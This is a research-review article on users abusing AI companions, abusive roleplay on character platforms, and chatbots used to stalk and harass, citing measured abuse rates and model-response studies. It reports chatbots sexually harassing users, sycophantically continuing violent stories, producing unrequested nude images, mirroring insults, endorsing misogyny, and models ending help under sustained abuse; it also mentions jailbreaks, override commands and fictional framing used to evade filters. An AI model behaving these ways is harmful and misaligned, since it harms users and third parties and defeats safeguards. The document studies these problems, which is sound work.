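# Abuse of AI companions, and the use of chatbots to stalk and harass

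## What abuse of an AI companion means

AI companions are chatbots that people design or use as friends, partners or fictional characters. Some users abuse their companions, and some people use chatbots to abuse other people. In the simplest case, a user repeatedly calls a companion stupid and worthless and threatens to delete it. Another user writes an assault scene with a chatbot that plays a fictional character. A third person asks a chatbot how to find out where his ex-partner has moved and how to make her answer him. People call all three abuse, but they differ in who can be harmed, and therefore in how people should respond.

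### Companions and general-purpose chatbots

An AI companion keeps a consistent personality and remembers its user. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines role-play companions by their lasting persona, stored memories and backstory, and emotionally responsive replies. Replika, which Luka launched in 2017, gives each user one companion to customise. Character.AI, which former Google engineers founded in 2021, offers a catalogue of characters that other users have written. *Beyond Her* puts Replika at more than 30 million registered users by mid-2024, and Character.AI at more than 28 million monthly users.

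Whether a chatbot counts as a companion depends partly on how its user treats it. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are primarily assistants, which people use to look things up, write code or draft letters. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes companions, which developers design to foster a long-term emotional bond, from assistants, which they design to get a task done. But *Stereotypically Yours* (2026) describes people who prompt ChatGPT to take on a personality and act as their companion. A survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of internet-using US adults have social interactions with models such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot.

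Companion use is also common among young people. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, November 2026).

### How a character comes about

To make a character on Character.AI, the creator fills in a form. According to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), the creator must supply a name and a greeting, and may add a tagline, a description and a definition. All of this text, here called the character description, goes into a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of writing to predict which words come next. The model then writes the character's side of every conversation. The greeting usually opens the chat, so the creator can set the scene and the user's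 role in it before the user types anything. The character may be a real person, a fictional figure or the creator's own invention, and it is public unless the creator chooses otherwise.

Developers can also build a persona by training the model further, which gives a more faithful character. This takes a lot of data and computing power, as Deng and colleagues point out, so it does not suit a site where anyone can make a character quickly. People can also write a "character card", a file that describes a persona's personality, style of speech and relationship to the user, on one site and load it into another company's model.

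A character description is evidence of what its creator wanted, but Kieserman and colleagues note that it does not show how the chatbot behaves in conversation. A platform's filter also guarantees little about what the description contains. The researchers confirmed that Character.AI checks new characters for forbidden keywords, yet they came across one described as a paedophile, and it was still there several months after they reported it.

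A chatbot's behaviour also depends on its underlying model. After initial training, developers adjust the model using people's ratings of its replies, making highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Raters tend to like agreement, so the model becomes sycophantic, meaning it tends to flatter or validate the user even when the answer is false or harmful. In *Invisible No More*, a study of chatbots' part in violence against women and girls, McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) argue that this training also makes the model more likely to continue whatever story the user has begun, including a violent one. This fault is hard to spot in a companion because a supportive partner who always agrees appears to be what the product is meant to provide. McGlynn and colleagues had access only to public documents and outside tests, so they describe the tendency but do not measure how often it overrides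 the model's safety training.

### Three practices and their reverse

Three questions separate the practices: who can come to harm, whether the conversation concerns a real person, and what the chatbot contributes.

*Abuse of a chatbot* means insults, threats, humiliation or sexual aggression that a user directs at the chatbot itself. The term describes the user's conduct and leaves open whether a chatbot can be wronged. Some users feel, or come close to feeling, that it can. *Digital Companionship* (2025) describes people who felt obliged to protect their AI partner's "memories" but stopped short of treating the partner as conscious.

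*Simulated abuse* is a roleplay in which the user and chatbot together write and act out violence, rape or domestic abuse. Kieserman and colleagues found that many users want a dominant chatbot character and a weaker role for themselves, so the user may well be playing the victim.

*Chatbot-enabled abuse* is abuse of a real person for which the abuser got advice, material or encouragement from a chatbot. The victim usually takes no part in the conversation and may never learn of it. The term applies only if someone was abused, so it doesn't cover a question the chatbot refuses to answer or an answer nobody acts on, though either is a warning sign and sometimes an attempt.

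| Practice | Who can come to harm | Is a real person the target? | What the chatbot contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of a chatbot | Nobody directly; perhaps other people, if the habit carries over | No | A target and its replies |
| Simulated abuse | Nobody directly; perhaps the user, or other people later | Usually not | Half of the story |
| Chatbot-enabled abuse | The person whom the user pursues | Yes | Advice, material or encouragement |
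| Harassment by a chatbot (the reverse case) | The user | Yes, the user | The unwanted messages themselves |

Much of the research on companions concerns the reverse case in the last row. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 reviews of Replika from the Google Play Store and narrowed them to 35,105 negative ones. They found complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot in 800 of these. Reviewers described advances that continued after they objected (177 reviews) and unwanted exchanges of photographs (106). *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) looks at a non-sexual case, in which users of Robert, a chatbot on the Chinese social network Weibo, kept complaining of its harsh tone.

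Zhang and colleagues studied screenshots that Replika users had posted on Reddit and found harmful behaviour by the AI in 29.3% of 35,390 posts and conversation excerpts. People post the exchanges that struck them, so the figure does not measure how often harm occurs in ordinary conversations. Their way of assigning responsibility is more useful for distinguishing kinds of abuse. They classify the AI as a perpetrator, instigator, facilitator or enabler, according to how far it initiated the harm and how far it took part. A companion that starts sending sexual messages to someone who wanted a friend initiates the harm, while a chatbot that helps a man write threats to his ex-wife takes part in harm that he initiated.

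Whether the user wanted the treatment also matters. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) notes that Character.AI's catalogue includes characters with names like "Alice the Bully", and warns that choosing such characters for a test could artificially inflate the rate of harm. A user who picks Alice has asked for bullying, but one of the 16 users Deng and colleagues interviewed had companions turn "too sexual or suggestive" without looking for anything of the kind. In a case between these two, another interviewee went to a harsh character to vent, the character answered in kind, and the exchange grew more and more toxic. Classifying that conversation as either abuse of a chatbot or harassment by one would be arbitrary, since each side was provoking the other.

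### Hard examples

Suppose a man models an AI companion on his ex-partner, giving it her name, her turns of phrase and perhaps some of their old messages. If he insults it in private, he is abusing a chatbot. Because she never reads the insults, they do not harass her, although she could fairly object to his use of her messages. The case changes if he makes the character public, because strangers can then find a copy of her and do what they like with it. It changes again if he asks the companion what would frighten her, or uses it to plan what he will say at her door. If he then goes there, he has used the chatbot to help him abuse a real person. McGlynn and colleagues allow for this overlap, noting that the personas in simulated abuse are fictional but may copy people the user knows.

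A novelist who has a chatbot play a violent husband is taking part in simulated abuse as defined above, even though nobody comes to harm. The term describes only what a conversation contains, and deciding whether anyone is to blame requires further facts. A villain whose methods would work outside the novel is a harder case. McGlynn and colleagues list fictional framing among the ways harmful material gets past filters. If a scene includes a usable plan for tracking a woman's movements, it makes little difference to her that a character recites it. The sensible test is what a reader could do with the text. Most fiction passes easily, because a frightening scene seldom needs working instructions.

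A woman whose former partner keeps appearing outside her office might ask a chatbot how stalkers find people. She is trying to protect herself, and on any reasonable reading the conversation involves no abuse, yet her question may match a stalker's word for word. McGlynn and colleagues note that people who want help stalking someone rarely say so in one message, and may present the request as curiosity or affection. Whether a request is abuse therefore depends on its purpose, which is often unclear from a single message. Refusing every question about stalking would still be a bad solution, since it would turn away the people who most need to know. Survivors' organisations have been developing chatbots to support victims.

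### The typology in *Invisible No More*

In March 2026, McGlynn and colleagues, most of them at Durham and Swansea universities, published a different classification, with four categories based on the chatbot's role. Their five months of work included 15 interviews with specialists in violence against women, technology and regulation. They lacked the time and money to interview victims safely, so they relied instead on published testimony and on organisations that support victims.

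Chatbot-*driven* violence is abuse that the chatbot initiates, as when a companion sends unwanted sexual messages or behaves like a controlling partner. This includes the reverse case described above, but it is broader because the person harmed need not be the user. McGlynn and colleagues include the images of real women that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made around the start of 2026. Users had asked for the women in bikinis or underwear, and Grok sometimes produced nudity nobody had requested. In those cases the user began the abuse and the chatbot made it worse, so "driven" describes only part of what happened.

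Chatbot-*enabled* violence corresponds closely to chatbot-enabled abuse, and its main examples are stalking, online harassment and the grooming of children. McGlynn and colleagues avoid the more usual word "facilitated" because they think it suggests a neutral technology that people misuse. They argue that chatbots are markedly more dangerous than earlier tools because they tailor advice to a particular victim and encourage the person asking. This is plausible, but it is an inference from what chatbots can do, and it needs support from cases and tests.

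In chatbot-*simulated* violence, a user and a chatbot together produce scenes of rape, incest or child sexual abuse. McGlynn and colleagues distrust the word "roleplay" because "play" makes the conduct sound harmless. They count the simulation as a form of violence against women and girls because it may desensitise users to violence and let them rehearse it. Research could support or refute both causal claims, so it seems better not to assume them in the definition.

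Chatbot-*normalising* violence covers replies that make abuse seem ordinary. Replika, for instance, agreed with a user who had insulted women in general. This type can occur alongside any of the other three, which also overlap with one another. McGlynn and colleagues class a companion's unprompted invitation to a sexual roleplay as both driving and simulating violence.

This typology classifies what chatbots do, so it has no clear place for the man who berates his companion every evening. If the chatbot accepts his sexist insults, the exchange might count as normalising, since that type includes a failure to challenge derogatory language, but the label would describe the chatbot's response rather than his conduct.

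### Two separate literatures

The literature review that McGlynn and colleagues built on has the same gap. They searched seven academic databases and ordinary search engines for work that combined terms for chatbots with terms such as harassment, coercion and stalking. The search ended in January 2026 and returned 2,345 studies. Only 16 remained after a closer reading: 12 academic studies and four reports from organisations such as UNESCO.

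Even these 16 are weak evidence about current chatbots. Six of the academic studies cover only Replika, and nine use data from 2023 or earlier, which predates several generations of models. McGlynn and colleagues count only five as peer-reviewed and describe the rest as conference papers and preprints. That understates the review some of the conference papers received, because leading computing conferences referee full papers much as journals do.

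Only one of the 12 academic studies, on ChatGPT's answers about rape, presented its subject as violence against women. Five touched on the connection. The other six described conduct that McGlynn and colleagues recognised as violence against women, but that the studies had not identified as such. In one of these six, a test found that chatbots gave advice on harassing particular people online. McGlynn and colleagues use the term "epistemic invisibility" for cases where researchers miss a harm because their concepts don't cover it. The pattern among the 12 studies supports their view. The fall from 2,345 to 16 is weaker evidence, since very broad search terms always return many irrelevant results.

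McGlynn and colleagues' search also turned up studies of men who verbally abuse chatbots and voice assistants such as Alexa. They called this conduct "concerning, and related" but left it out, which was reasonable in a study of harm to women and girls. Namvarpour and colleagues, who come from research on human-computer interaction, cite an earlier complaint that too little work existed on either chatbots that mistreat users or users who mistreat chatbots. Mostly, then, different researchers study how people treat chatbots and how people use chatbots against women, and few studies follow the same users across both.

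## How often users abuse chatbots, and how the chatbots reply

### What Replika users described in 2022

In January 2022 two news stories reported that some Replika users were abusing their companions and boasting about it on Reddit. *Men Are Creating AI Girlfriends and Then Verbally Abusing Them* (Bardhan, 2022) quoted a man who berated his chatbot every time it tried to speak up, sometimes for hours. Another user said he routinely insulted his Replika and apologised the next day. A third told his companion that it was designed to fail and threatened to uninstall the app, and he said it begged him not to. A day later, *Men are creating AI girlfriends, verbally abusing them, and bragging about it* (Taylor, 2022) described a user who called his "girlfriend" degrading names, pretended to hit her and pull her hair, and then begged for forgiveness.

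Such accounts show that the practice exists and some of the forms it takes. Both reporters compared the cycle of cruelty and apology to domestic abuse. But neither counted the posts, so their accounts don't show how common the abuse was among Replika's users, who numbered about 7 million at the time. Bardhan wrote that the abusers were often men who had created a digital girlfriend, but she gave no figures. Anonymous users who brag may also exaggerate.

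Reddit posts could understate or overstate how often users abuse companions. Moderators deleted the worst posts, and many abusive users presumably never posted. But Bardhan noted that most of the Replika conversations people shared were affectionate, and some users wrote in to condemn anyone who mistreated a companion. Public posts may also differ greatly from private use. In *Me and My Bot* (2026), a later study of companion forums on Reddit, sexual roleplay was the main subject of fewer than 8% of posts about relationships with chatbots, while companionship and romance each accounted for roughly six times as many. Forum rules against explicit material may explain part of this. People may also prefer not to discuss sex with strangers, and they could be just as reluctant to discuss their own cruelty.

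### Why the measured rates differ

To measure how common abuse is, researchers need conversations that users did not choose to publish. In an early study of logs from Jabberwacky, a chatbot for open-ended chat, De Angeli and Carpenter tied 10% of users' words to insults or offensive language, according to *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* (2023). In *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) cite earlier research that put abuse at 5% to 30% of users' messages, and they study three more systems. The largest recent study, *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* by Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), examines 777,453 English conversations.

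Two other figures come from narrower groups. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) reports on chatbots that contacted people who had posted toxic comments, to encourage them to reflect. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) analysed screenshots of companion chats that users had posted on Reddit.

| Source and system | What the researchers counted | Out of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
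| De Angeli and Carpenter: Jabberwacky | Words tied to insults or offensive language | All words from users | 10% |
| Cercas Curry and colleagues: CarbonBot | Abusive ratings | Ratings of all users' messages | 6.7% |
| Cercas Curry and colleagues: ELIZA | Abusive ratings | Ratings of messages chosen partly by keyword | 21.2% |
| Cercas Curry and colleagues: Alana v2 | Abusive ratings | Ratings of messages chosen partly by keyword | 27.2% |
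| Zeng and colleagues: 25 language models | Messages that either of two detectors flagged | All users' messages | 4.96% |
| Zeng and colleagues: 25 language models | Conversations with a flagged message | All conversations | 6.82% |
| *Taming Toxic Talk*: chatbots for intervention | Conversations with trolling or hostility | Conversations with people who had posted toxic comments | 21% |
| Chu and colleagues: several AI companions | Dialogues with a harmful message from either side | Dialogues in screenshots on Reddit | 26.78% |

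The rates vary partly because some count abusive messages and others count conversations that contain abuse. One insult in a conversation of 20 user messages is 5% of the messages but makes the whole conversation count as abusive. In the logs that Zeng and colleagues used, the two rates are close because an average conversation contains only about two messages from the user. They could differ much more in a companion chat that runs for months. None of the studies in the table reports the share of *users* who abuse chatbots, which is what people usually want to know. The same percentage of abusive messages could come from a small group of persistent abusers or a large group who each swear once.

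The systems also attract different people for different purposes. Someone whom a chatbot approaches about toxic comments they have posted is more likely than most people to be rude to it. Measured rates of abuse also depend on how researchers define it, since one may count every swear word and another only insults aimed at the chatbot. *Taming Toxic Talk* counts cursing, dismissiveness and attempts to get around the chatbot's rules as trolling or hostility.

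A raw total is even harder to interpret. In a January 2026 article on the University of Technology Sydney website, the law professor Ramona Vijeyarasa writes that the feminised chatbot of Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, received 95,000 sexually harassing messages in one year. Without the total number of messages the chatbot received, the rate of harassment can't be calculated.

### The claim that half of exchanges are abusive

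Vijeyarasa's article also says that a 2025 study found "up to 50%" of exchanges between people and machines to be verbally abusive. She cites a range of 10% to 44% from a 2020 study, but doesn't explain what counts as an exchange. Live Science's *'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'* reprinted the 50% claim, and Carroll repeated it in *Are AI Agents Contributing to Gender Stereotypes?* He wrote that the 2025 study appeared that August in the *Journal of Development Policy and Practice*, and quoted a phrase from it about the "reproduction of notions of non-consensual sexual activity".

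That phrase comes from the abstract of *Allusions of Dystopian Technocultures* (Gupta and Chhabria, 2026), which uses the concepts of othering and objectification to analyse how AI affects women in sex work and care work. The abstract describes no chat logs, sample or count of abusive messages. An article of this kind may well quote a prevalence figure, but the figure would probably come from another source.

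No known measurement supports the 50% figure. Several outlets report it, but they all repeat the same sentence, so they are not independent evidence. Even if the figure originally came from a study of chatbot logs, "up to" would mean that 50% was the highest rate found for some system or group, not a typical rate.

### ConvAbuse

Cercas Curry and colleagues drew on messages that people had sent to three different systems. Alana v2 was a social chatbot with a female name and voice, which Alexa users in the United States talked to in 2017 and 2018 as part of a university competition. CarbonBot tried to persuade air travellers on Facebook Messenger to buy carbon offsets. The ELIZA logs, from 2002 to 2007, came from a web version of a 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist. All this data predates ChatGPT, and none of the three systems was built to be a long-term companion.

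Eight gender-studies students rated 6,837 messages and could see the preceding turns of each conversation. At least three students rated each message. Their scale ran from +1 for a harmless message to −3 for strong abuse, and every score below zero counted as abusive, including "mildly offensive but still conversational". About 20% of the 20,710 ratings were below zero, and 27% of the messages had at least one such rating.

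To collect enough abuse to study, the researchers drew extra messages from the Alana v2 and ELIZA conversations that contained words from a list of profanities or a list of hate speech, so the percentages for those two systems are not ordinary rates. They rated everything from CarbonBot, which had less data. Only CarbonBot's 6.7% describes a system's traffic as a whole, but CarbonBot sells carbon offsets, and few people get emotionally involved with a chatbot like that.

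Users aimed 92% of the abuse at the system itself, whereas most abuse on Twitter targets third parties. Sexual harassment made up 39.65% of the abuse, followed by sexism at 19.44% and attacks on the system's intelligence at 12.41%. Cercas Curry and colleagues put sexism and sexual harassment together at more than half. But 47% of the sexist messages also counted as sexual harassment, so the combined share is probably closer to 50% than to the 59% you get by adding the two figures.

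Alana v2 received significantly more sexual and sexist abuse than the other two chatbots. Its female voice may have encouraged this, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of gender. Alana also had a different purpose and different users, and it was the only one people spoke to aloud. ELIZA has a female-sounding name too, and drew more general insults and attacks on its intelligence.

Cercas Curry and colleagues then tested how well software could detect the abuse. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of flagged messages that really are abusive with the share of abusive messages that the detector catches. They averaged it over abusive and harmless messages. A list of banned words scored 54.56, compared with 32.07 for random guessing. Perspective, a commercial tool whose training included comments on Wikipedia and news sites, scored 74.04. BERT, an early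 language model that the researchers had trained further on the ConvAbuse messages, scored highest, at 88.92.

BERT scored 37.55 at detecting abuse after training on offensive tweets, but 88.41 after training on a collection of Wikipedia comments around 40 times larger than the other training sets. Showing it the earlier turns of the conversation did not help. It did much worse at judging how severe the abuse was (50.15) or whom it targeted (32.90), and it often confused sexism with sexual harassment.

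People also found some of these judgements difficult. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, the students' agreement with one another was 0.69 on whether a message was abusive and 0.84 on sexual harassment, but 0.26 on whether the abuse was explicit or implicit. They generally pictured the user as a white heterosexual man unless the conversation suggested otherwise, which may have affected how they read ambiguous remarks.

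### Logs from current research

About one in five of the messages used to test the ConvAbuse detectors was abusive. Abuse is probably much rarer in ordinary traffic, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the messages a detector flags. Zeng and colleagues' study shows how much this matters. It was published in September 2026, but its conversations date from April to August 2023, when volunteers tested general-purpose chatbots, often by provoking them, on a demonstration page and on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing language models.

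The researchers ran two detectors over almost 1.5 million user messages. One searched for phrases such as insults, threats and commands to ignore previous instructions. The other was OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier that scores messages for harmful content. At least one of the two flagged 4.96% of messages, but the moderation tool classed only 10.2% of the messages flagged by the phrase list as harassment or hate. The tool cannot distinguish insults aimed at the chatbot from requests to write something offensive about someone else, and such requests made up most of the messages that it alone flagged for harassment or hate.

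A language model checked samples of the flagged messages and confirmed 30.0% of the insults, 11.5% of the profanity and 82.4% of the jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. After correcting for false alarms, Zeng and colleagues estimate that users mistreat the chatbot in 0.90% of messages. Around half of the confirmed cases from the phrase list were attempts at coercion or requests for sexual content, so insults and threats alone must be rarer.

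That correction accounts for false alarms but not for abuse that both detectors missed. One of the researchers checked 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four cases of mistreatment in the broad sense. If that share held for all unflagged messages, the true rate would be above 10%. The sample is far too small to support such an estimate, but it is enough to make the 0.90% figure look less certain than its narrow error margin suggests.

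Abuse also varied widely between models. The share of conversations with harassment, as measured by the moderation tool, ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1 to 7.21% for FastChat-T5, a small open model. To test whether some models provoke their users, Zeng and colleagues separated users' first messages, which come before the model has written anything, from their later ones. The first messages varied much more between models, even after the researchers removed duplicates, so most of the difference comes from who chooses a model or what they intend to try on it. A company whose companion receives a lot of abuse may simply have attracted abusive users.

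Within a conversation, though, the chatbot's replies may still matter. Jailbreaks clustered in first messages, while insults and threats became more common as the session went on, which fits growing frustration. In 20 of 23 models, users were also more likely to send a hostile message straight after the chatbot had apologised. Chatbots tend to apologise when something has gone wrong, so the earlier failure could be causing both the apology and the anger. *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* suggests that people swear at a system when it behaves oddly without explanation, much as they would punish a person who broke the rules of conversation.

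*Taming Toxic Talk* (January 2026) reports on newer conversations, though with an unusual group of people. The share of conversations that included hostility fell from 29% in the first wave of the study to 11% in the second, after the researchers had changed the chatbots' approach. This suggests that the way a chatbot opens a conversation can affect how people treat it, although the two waves may have differed in other ways. The section on what companies can do discusses which replies work best against abuse.

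### Private chats and playful insults

Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, doubt that there is enough evidence to call insults to AI assistants a widespread problem. Apple, Amazon and Google do not release people's conversations with Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant. Lima and Morisseau argue that most published research relies on exchanges designed for research, in which someone writes a list of insults and records the replies, or asks volunteers to rate them.

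This objection is too sweeping for the whole field, because ConvAbuse and the Arena logs contain messages that users decided to send. But it holds for AI companions, where no company has published a representative sample. The existing logs also may not reflect how people treat chatbots in private. Alana v2 told its users about the competition, CarbonBot told its users that it was recording for research, and people came to the Arena to evaluate models. Cercas Curry and colleagues point out that users may be less abusive when they know a conversation isn't private. Rates for a companion that someone talks to alone could be higher, or lower if most users are fond of it.

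Lima and Morisseau's other objection is that people may tease a machine for fun, or swear at it to release tension. They cite Brahnam and De Angeli's observation that people seem to enjoy provoking and humiliating conversational programs, and mention the many amateur add-ons that make Alexa insult its owner. De Angeli and Brahnam also found that users insulted Jabberwacky more often and more aggressively than people insult one another, and concluded that the users knew their words were harmless.

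Chat logs rarely show whether a user was being playful. Two friends laughing at a phone could type the same words as a man who spends hours berating his AI girlfriend, and a detector would score them identically. Both are abuse of a chatbot under the definition used here, so playfulness has little effect on the count. But it matters a great deal in judging whether the abuse is worrying, which depends on whether the habit carries over to people. Lima and Morisseau recommend that companies share interaction data with researchers, and that researchers also interview users about what they meant. Nobody has yet done both with the users of an AI companion.

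### Harm in the Reddit screenshots

Private logs are not available, so the best large collection of companion chats is the one Chu and colleagues assembled from Reddit. They found 39,554 screenshots of conversations in posts made from January 2022 to December 2023 in forums about Replika, Character.AI, Chai and similar products. An image-reading model transcribed the screenshots, and got about 90% of a sample of 200 right. This left more than 30,000 dialogues, with a median length of five message bubbles.

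OpenAI's moderation tool scored each turn from 0 to 1 for harassment, violence, sexual content and self-harm. In 26.78% of the dialogues, at least one turn scored above 0.5. This figure counts turns by the chatbot as well as the user, and it includes sexual scenes that the user may have wanted and messages from people thinking of hurting themselves, so it is not the share of users who abuse their companions. It also covers only dialogues that people chose to post.

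People had a reason to post extreme material. When Chu and colleagues sorted the comments under harmful chatbot replies into topics, humour and entertainment was the largest theme, with over 25% of the topics. Commenters joked about the replies and praised the apps for them. The researchers acknowledge that their collection over-represents sensational exchanges. This bias also affects their finding that extreme sexual and violent language rose from early 2023, soon after activity in the Character.AI forum had surged. A change in who was posting, or in what people found funny, could have produced the rise without any change in private conversations.

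On the question of who begins, Chu and colleagues write that users "overwhelmingly initiate harmful dialogue". Their own counts do not support the adverb. They recorded the turn at which each side's score for a category first passed 0.5:

| Turn | Harassment: user / chatbot | Violence: user / chatbot | Sexual content: user / chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 827 / 679 | 662 / 623 | 674 / 383 |
| 2 | 529 / 780 | 395 / 597 | 295 / 458 |
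| 3 | 373 / 613 | 259 / 482 | 190 / 272 |
| 4 | 218 / 267 | 160 / 207 | 109 / 149 |

At the first turn, users account for more first cases of harassment, sexual content and violence than chatbots do, by a clear margin for sexual content and a very small one for violence. From the second turn on, chatbots lead in all three categories. Over the four turns together, chatbots account for 2,339 first cases of harassment and users for 1,947. For violence, the counts are 1,909 and 1,476. Sexual content is almost even. Self-harm is the only category in which users lead overall, by 164 to 70.

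Chu and colleagues take the later turns as a sign that chatbots react to what users begin. That may be partly right. If a user's insult is counted at the first turn and the chatbot's angry answer at the second, the chatbot's lead would reflect imitation. But the totals do not link each reply to the message before it, so they cannot show how often this happened. The first turn in a screenshot also may not be the first in the conversation, since a user might crop out the provocation or start the screenshot at the moment the chatbot did something outrageous. The counts are consistent with users starting more of the sexual exchanges, but they do not show who started the harassment and violence.

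### How companions replied

Chu and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, to sort the chatbots' replies to users' harmful messages into five types: playing along or flirting, scolding or retaliating, refusing politely or with humour, claiming not to know, and giving no coherent answer. The chatbots played along with about 60% to 70% of the sexual and violent messages and about 45% of the harassment. They refused or deflected fewer than 10% of the messages in each of these categories. For messages about self-harm, about 12% of replies were polite refusals and about 27% were incoherent or missing.

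These percentages rest on GPT-4.1's labels, which are unreliable. Two people independently labelled 100 of the replies, and GPT-4.1's accuracy against their labels was only 61.3%. If nearly four in ten labels are wrong, the difference between 45% and 60% could be smaller or larger than it appears, depending on which types the model confused. The safer conclusion is only that, in these screenshots, companions went along with users much more often than they refused.

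A separate analysis that did not rely on the labels gave a similar result. After a user's harmful message, the chatbot's harm score rose above its usual level, but the link was modest. A rise of 1 in the user's harassment score went with a rise of about 0.12 in the score of the chatbot's next reply. For sexual content, the rise was about 0.21.

Playing along is not always a fault. A chatbot that continues a sex scene an adult user has begun is doing what the user asked. But agreeing when a user mocks minorities, as a chatbot did in one of the screenshots, is a fault. The next section covers violent scenes that the user and chatbot write together.

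A more recent paper, *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested how Replika responds to dangerous remarks that nobody had selected for their shock value. A language model played nine users, most of them with a mental illness. One was an "incel", a member of an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of a partner. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful, rising to 31.2% when the incel character voiced violent thoughts. An emotion detector classed 39.8% of all the replies as curious, 20.7% as caring and almost none as disapproving. The simulated users mostly confided in Replika rather than abusing it, but a companion that hardly ever sounds disapproving is poorly equipped to object to insults.

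### How general-purpose chatbots replied

General-purpose chatbots can return abuse as well. Tantucci and Culpeper of Lancaster University studied how ChatGPT answered in heated human arguments. Desmarais (2026), in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*, reports that it produced insults, swear words and sarcasm. Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* describes this as AI learning to "seek revenge". The more modest description, that the model returns rudeness when given a hostile exchange to continue, fits the evidence without attributing a motive.

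Chatbots behaved quite differently when the user had an ordinary task and kept insulting them. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in July 2026 with scripted conversations in English and Chinese. Each conversation began with a harmless request, such as help with code or writing, and moved over five messages from frustration to sustained personal abuse. The percentages below describe each model's replies to the fifth message in 48 such conversations. Three other language models labelled the replies by majority vote.

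| Model | Ended its help outright | Stepped back but left a way to resume | Still did some of the work | Objected to the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.2% | 22.9% | 25.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27.1% | 35.4% | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.8% | 25.0% | 22.9% | 14.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 87.5% | 14.6% | 97.9% |
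| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 64.6% | 16.7% | 64.6% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.0% | 29.2% | 91.7% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 6.2% | 79.2% | 75.0% |

A reply can count in more than one column, because a chatbot can object to an insult and still fix the code. Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 often did both. Claude Fable 5 nearly always objected and offered to help later, but seldom did any work in that reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro often ended the conversation in one sentence without mentioning the abuse. A single refusal rate would not show most of these differences.

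No model ended its help outright during the first three messages. Four replies did so at the fourth message, and 62 of 384 did at the fifth. Models seem more likely to do this after personal abuse than after complaints alone. In a smaller comparison using the same tasks, models ended their help outright in 1 of 64 conversations where the user stayed frustrated but never became insulting, and in 11 of 96 where the user was abusive. The scripts differed in several other ways, so Guey and colleagues do not treat the abuse as a proven cause. Human coders agreed fairly well with the labels for ending help outright, and less well with those for stepping back.

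These chatbots objected or withdrew much more readily than the companions in the Reddit screenshots. The improvement can't be credited to newer models, because the two studies differ in too many other ways. Guey and colleagues gave the models no character to play and wrote every insult themselves, while the Reddit users had picked companions that stay in character and then posted the replies they found worth sharing. A chatbot that said it was leaving still received the next message. In four conversations, a model ended its help at the fourth message, but in three of them it no longer did so at the fifth.

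## Violent and abusive roleplay on character platforms

Creators on character platforms write characters who are violent husbands, bullies or captors, so a scene can be abusive before the user types anything. At least one site suggests rape and domestic abuse as categories for new characters. On Character.AI, the platform researchers have studied most closely, the character is the aggressor more often than the user is.

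### What the platforms offer

Chub AI is a site where people write and share characters and choose a language model to play them. The options include models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Chub's own "uncensored" ones. The site had 11.3 million visits in January 2026. In February, McGlynn and colleagues found that "rape" was one of the first tags in the drop-down menu on its form for new characters, and that "violent rape" and "domestic abuse" were also standard tags. Chub's policy on text includes the instruction "Abuse the bots, not each other". Moderators check that creators tag their characters accurately, but the site does not restrict what the tags may describe.

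The executive summary of *Invisible No More* attributes a similar menu to Character.AI, but the chapter on simulated abuse and its screenshot show that the menu is Chub AI's. Character.AI's written policies are stricter and ban pornography and graphic violence. However, McGlynn and colleagues found no Character.AI policy on rape or incest in stories, and no public document on what the model itself may do when a scene turns abusive.

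A site's menu shows which scenes it offers, but not how many people use them. McGlynn and colleagues say the prevalence of non-consensual scenes needs more research, but they think it "highly likely" that such scenes are common, given how much non-consensual material mainstream pornography sites carry. That guess is reasonable for a site that advertises its lack of limits, but weaker for Character.AI, where the most popular kind of romance involves shy couples at school.

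In 2025 the research company Graphika found more than 10,000 chatbots on several character platforms that creators had labelled as sexualised minors or set up for sexual roleplay involving minors. This is the largest count that McGlynn and colleagues cite. They offer no comparable count of chatbots set up for roleplay of the rape or domestic abuse of adults, because most investigators have concentrated on child sexual abuse.

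### What creators write on Character.AI

The best evidence on violence between adults comes from Kieserman and colleagues, who collected 5,761,412 character descriptions from Character.AI between April and August 2025. They coded 2,468 of these for the kind of relationship each set up, including 1,468 from the most popular English-language characters, ranked by messages exchanged or by upvotes, and 1,000 from a random sample. The median popular character had almost 29 million exchanges with users, compared with 796 for the median character in the random sample. The researchers also read 2,078 Reddit posts to find out what users wanted from the site and what annoyed them.

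| What the description contains | Popular characters | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
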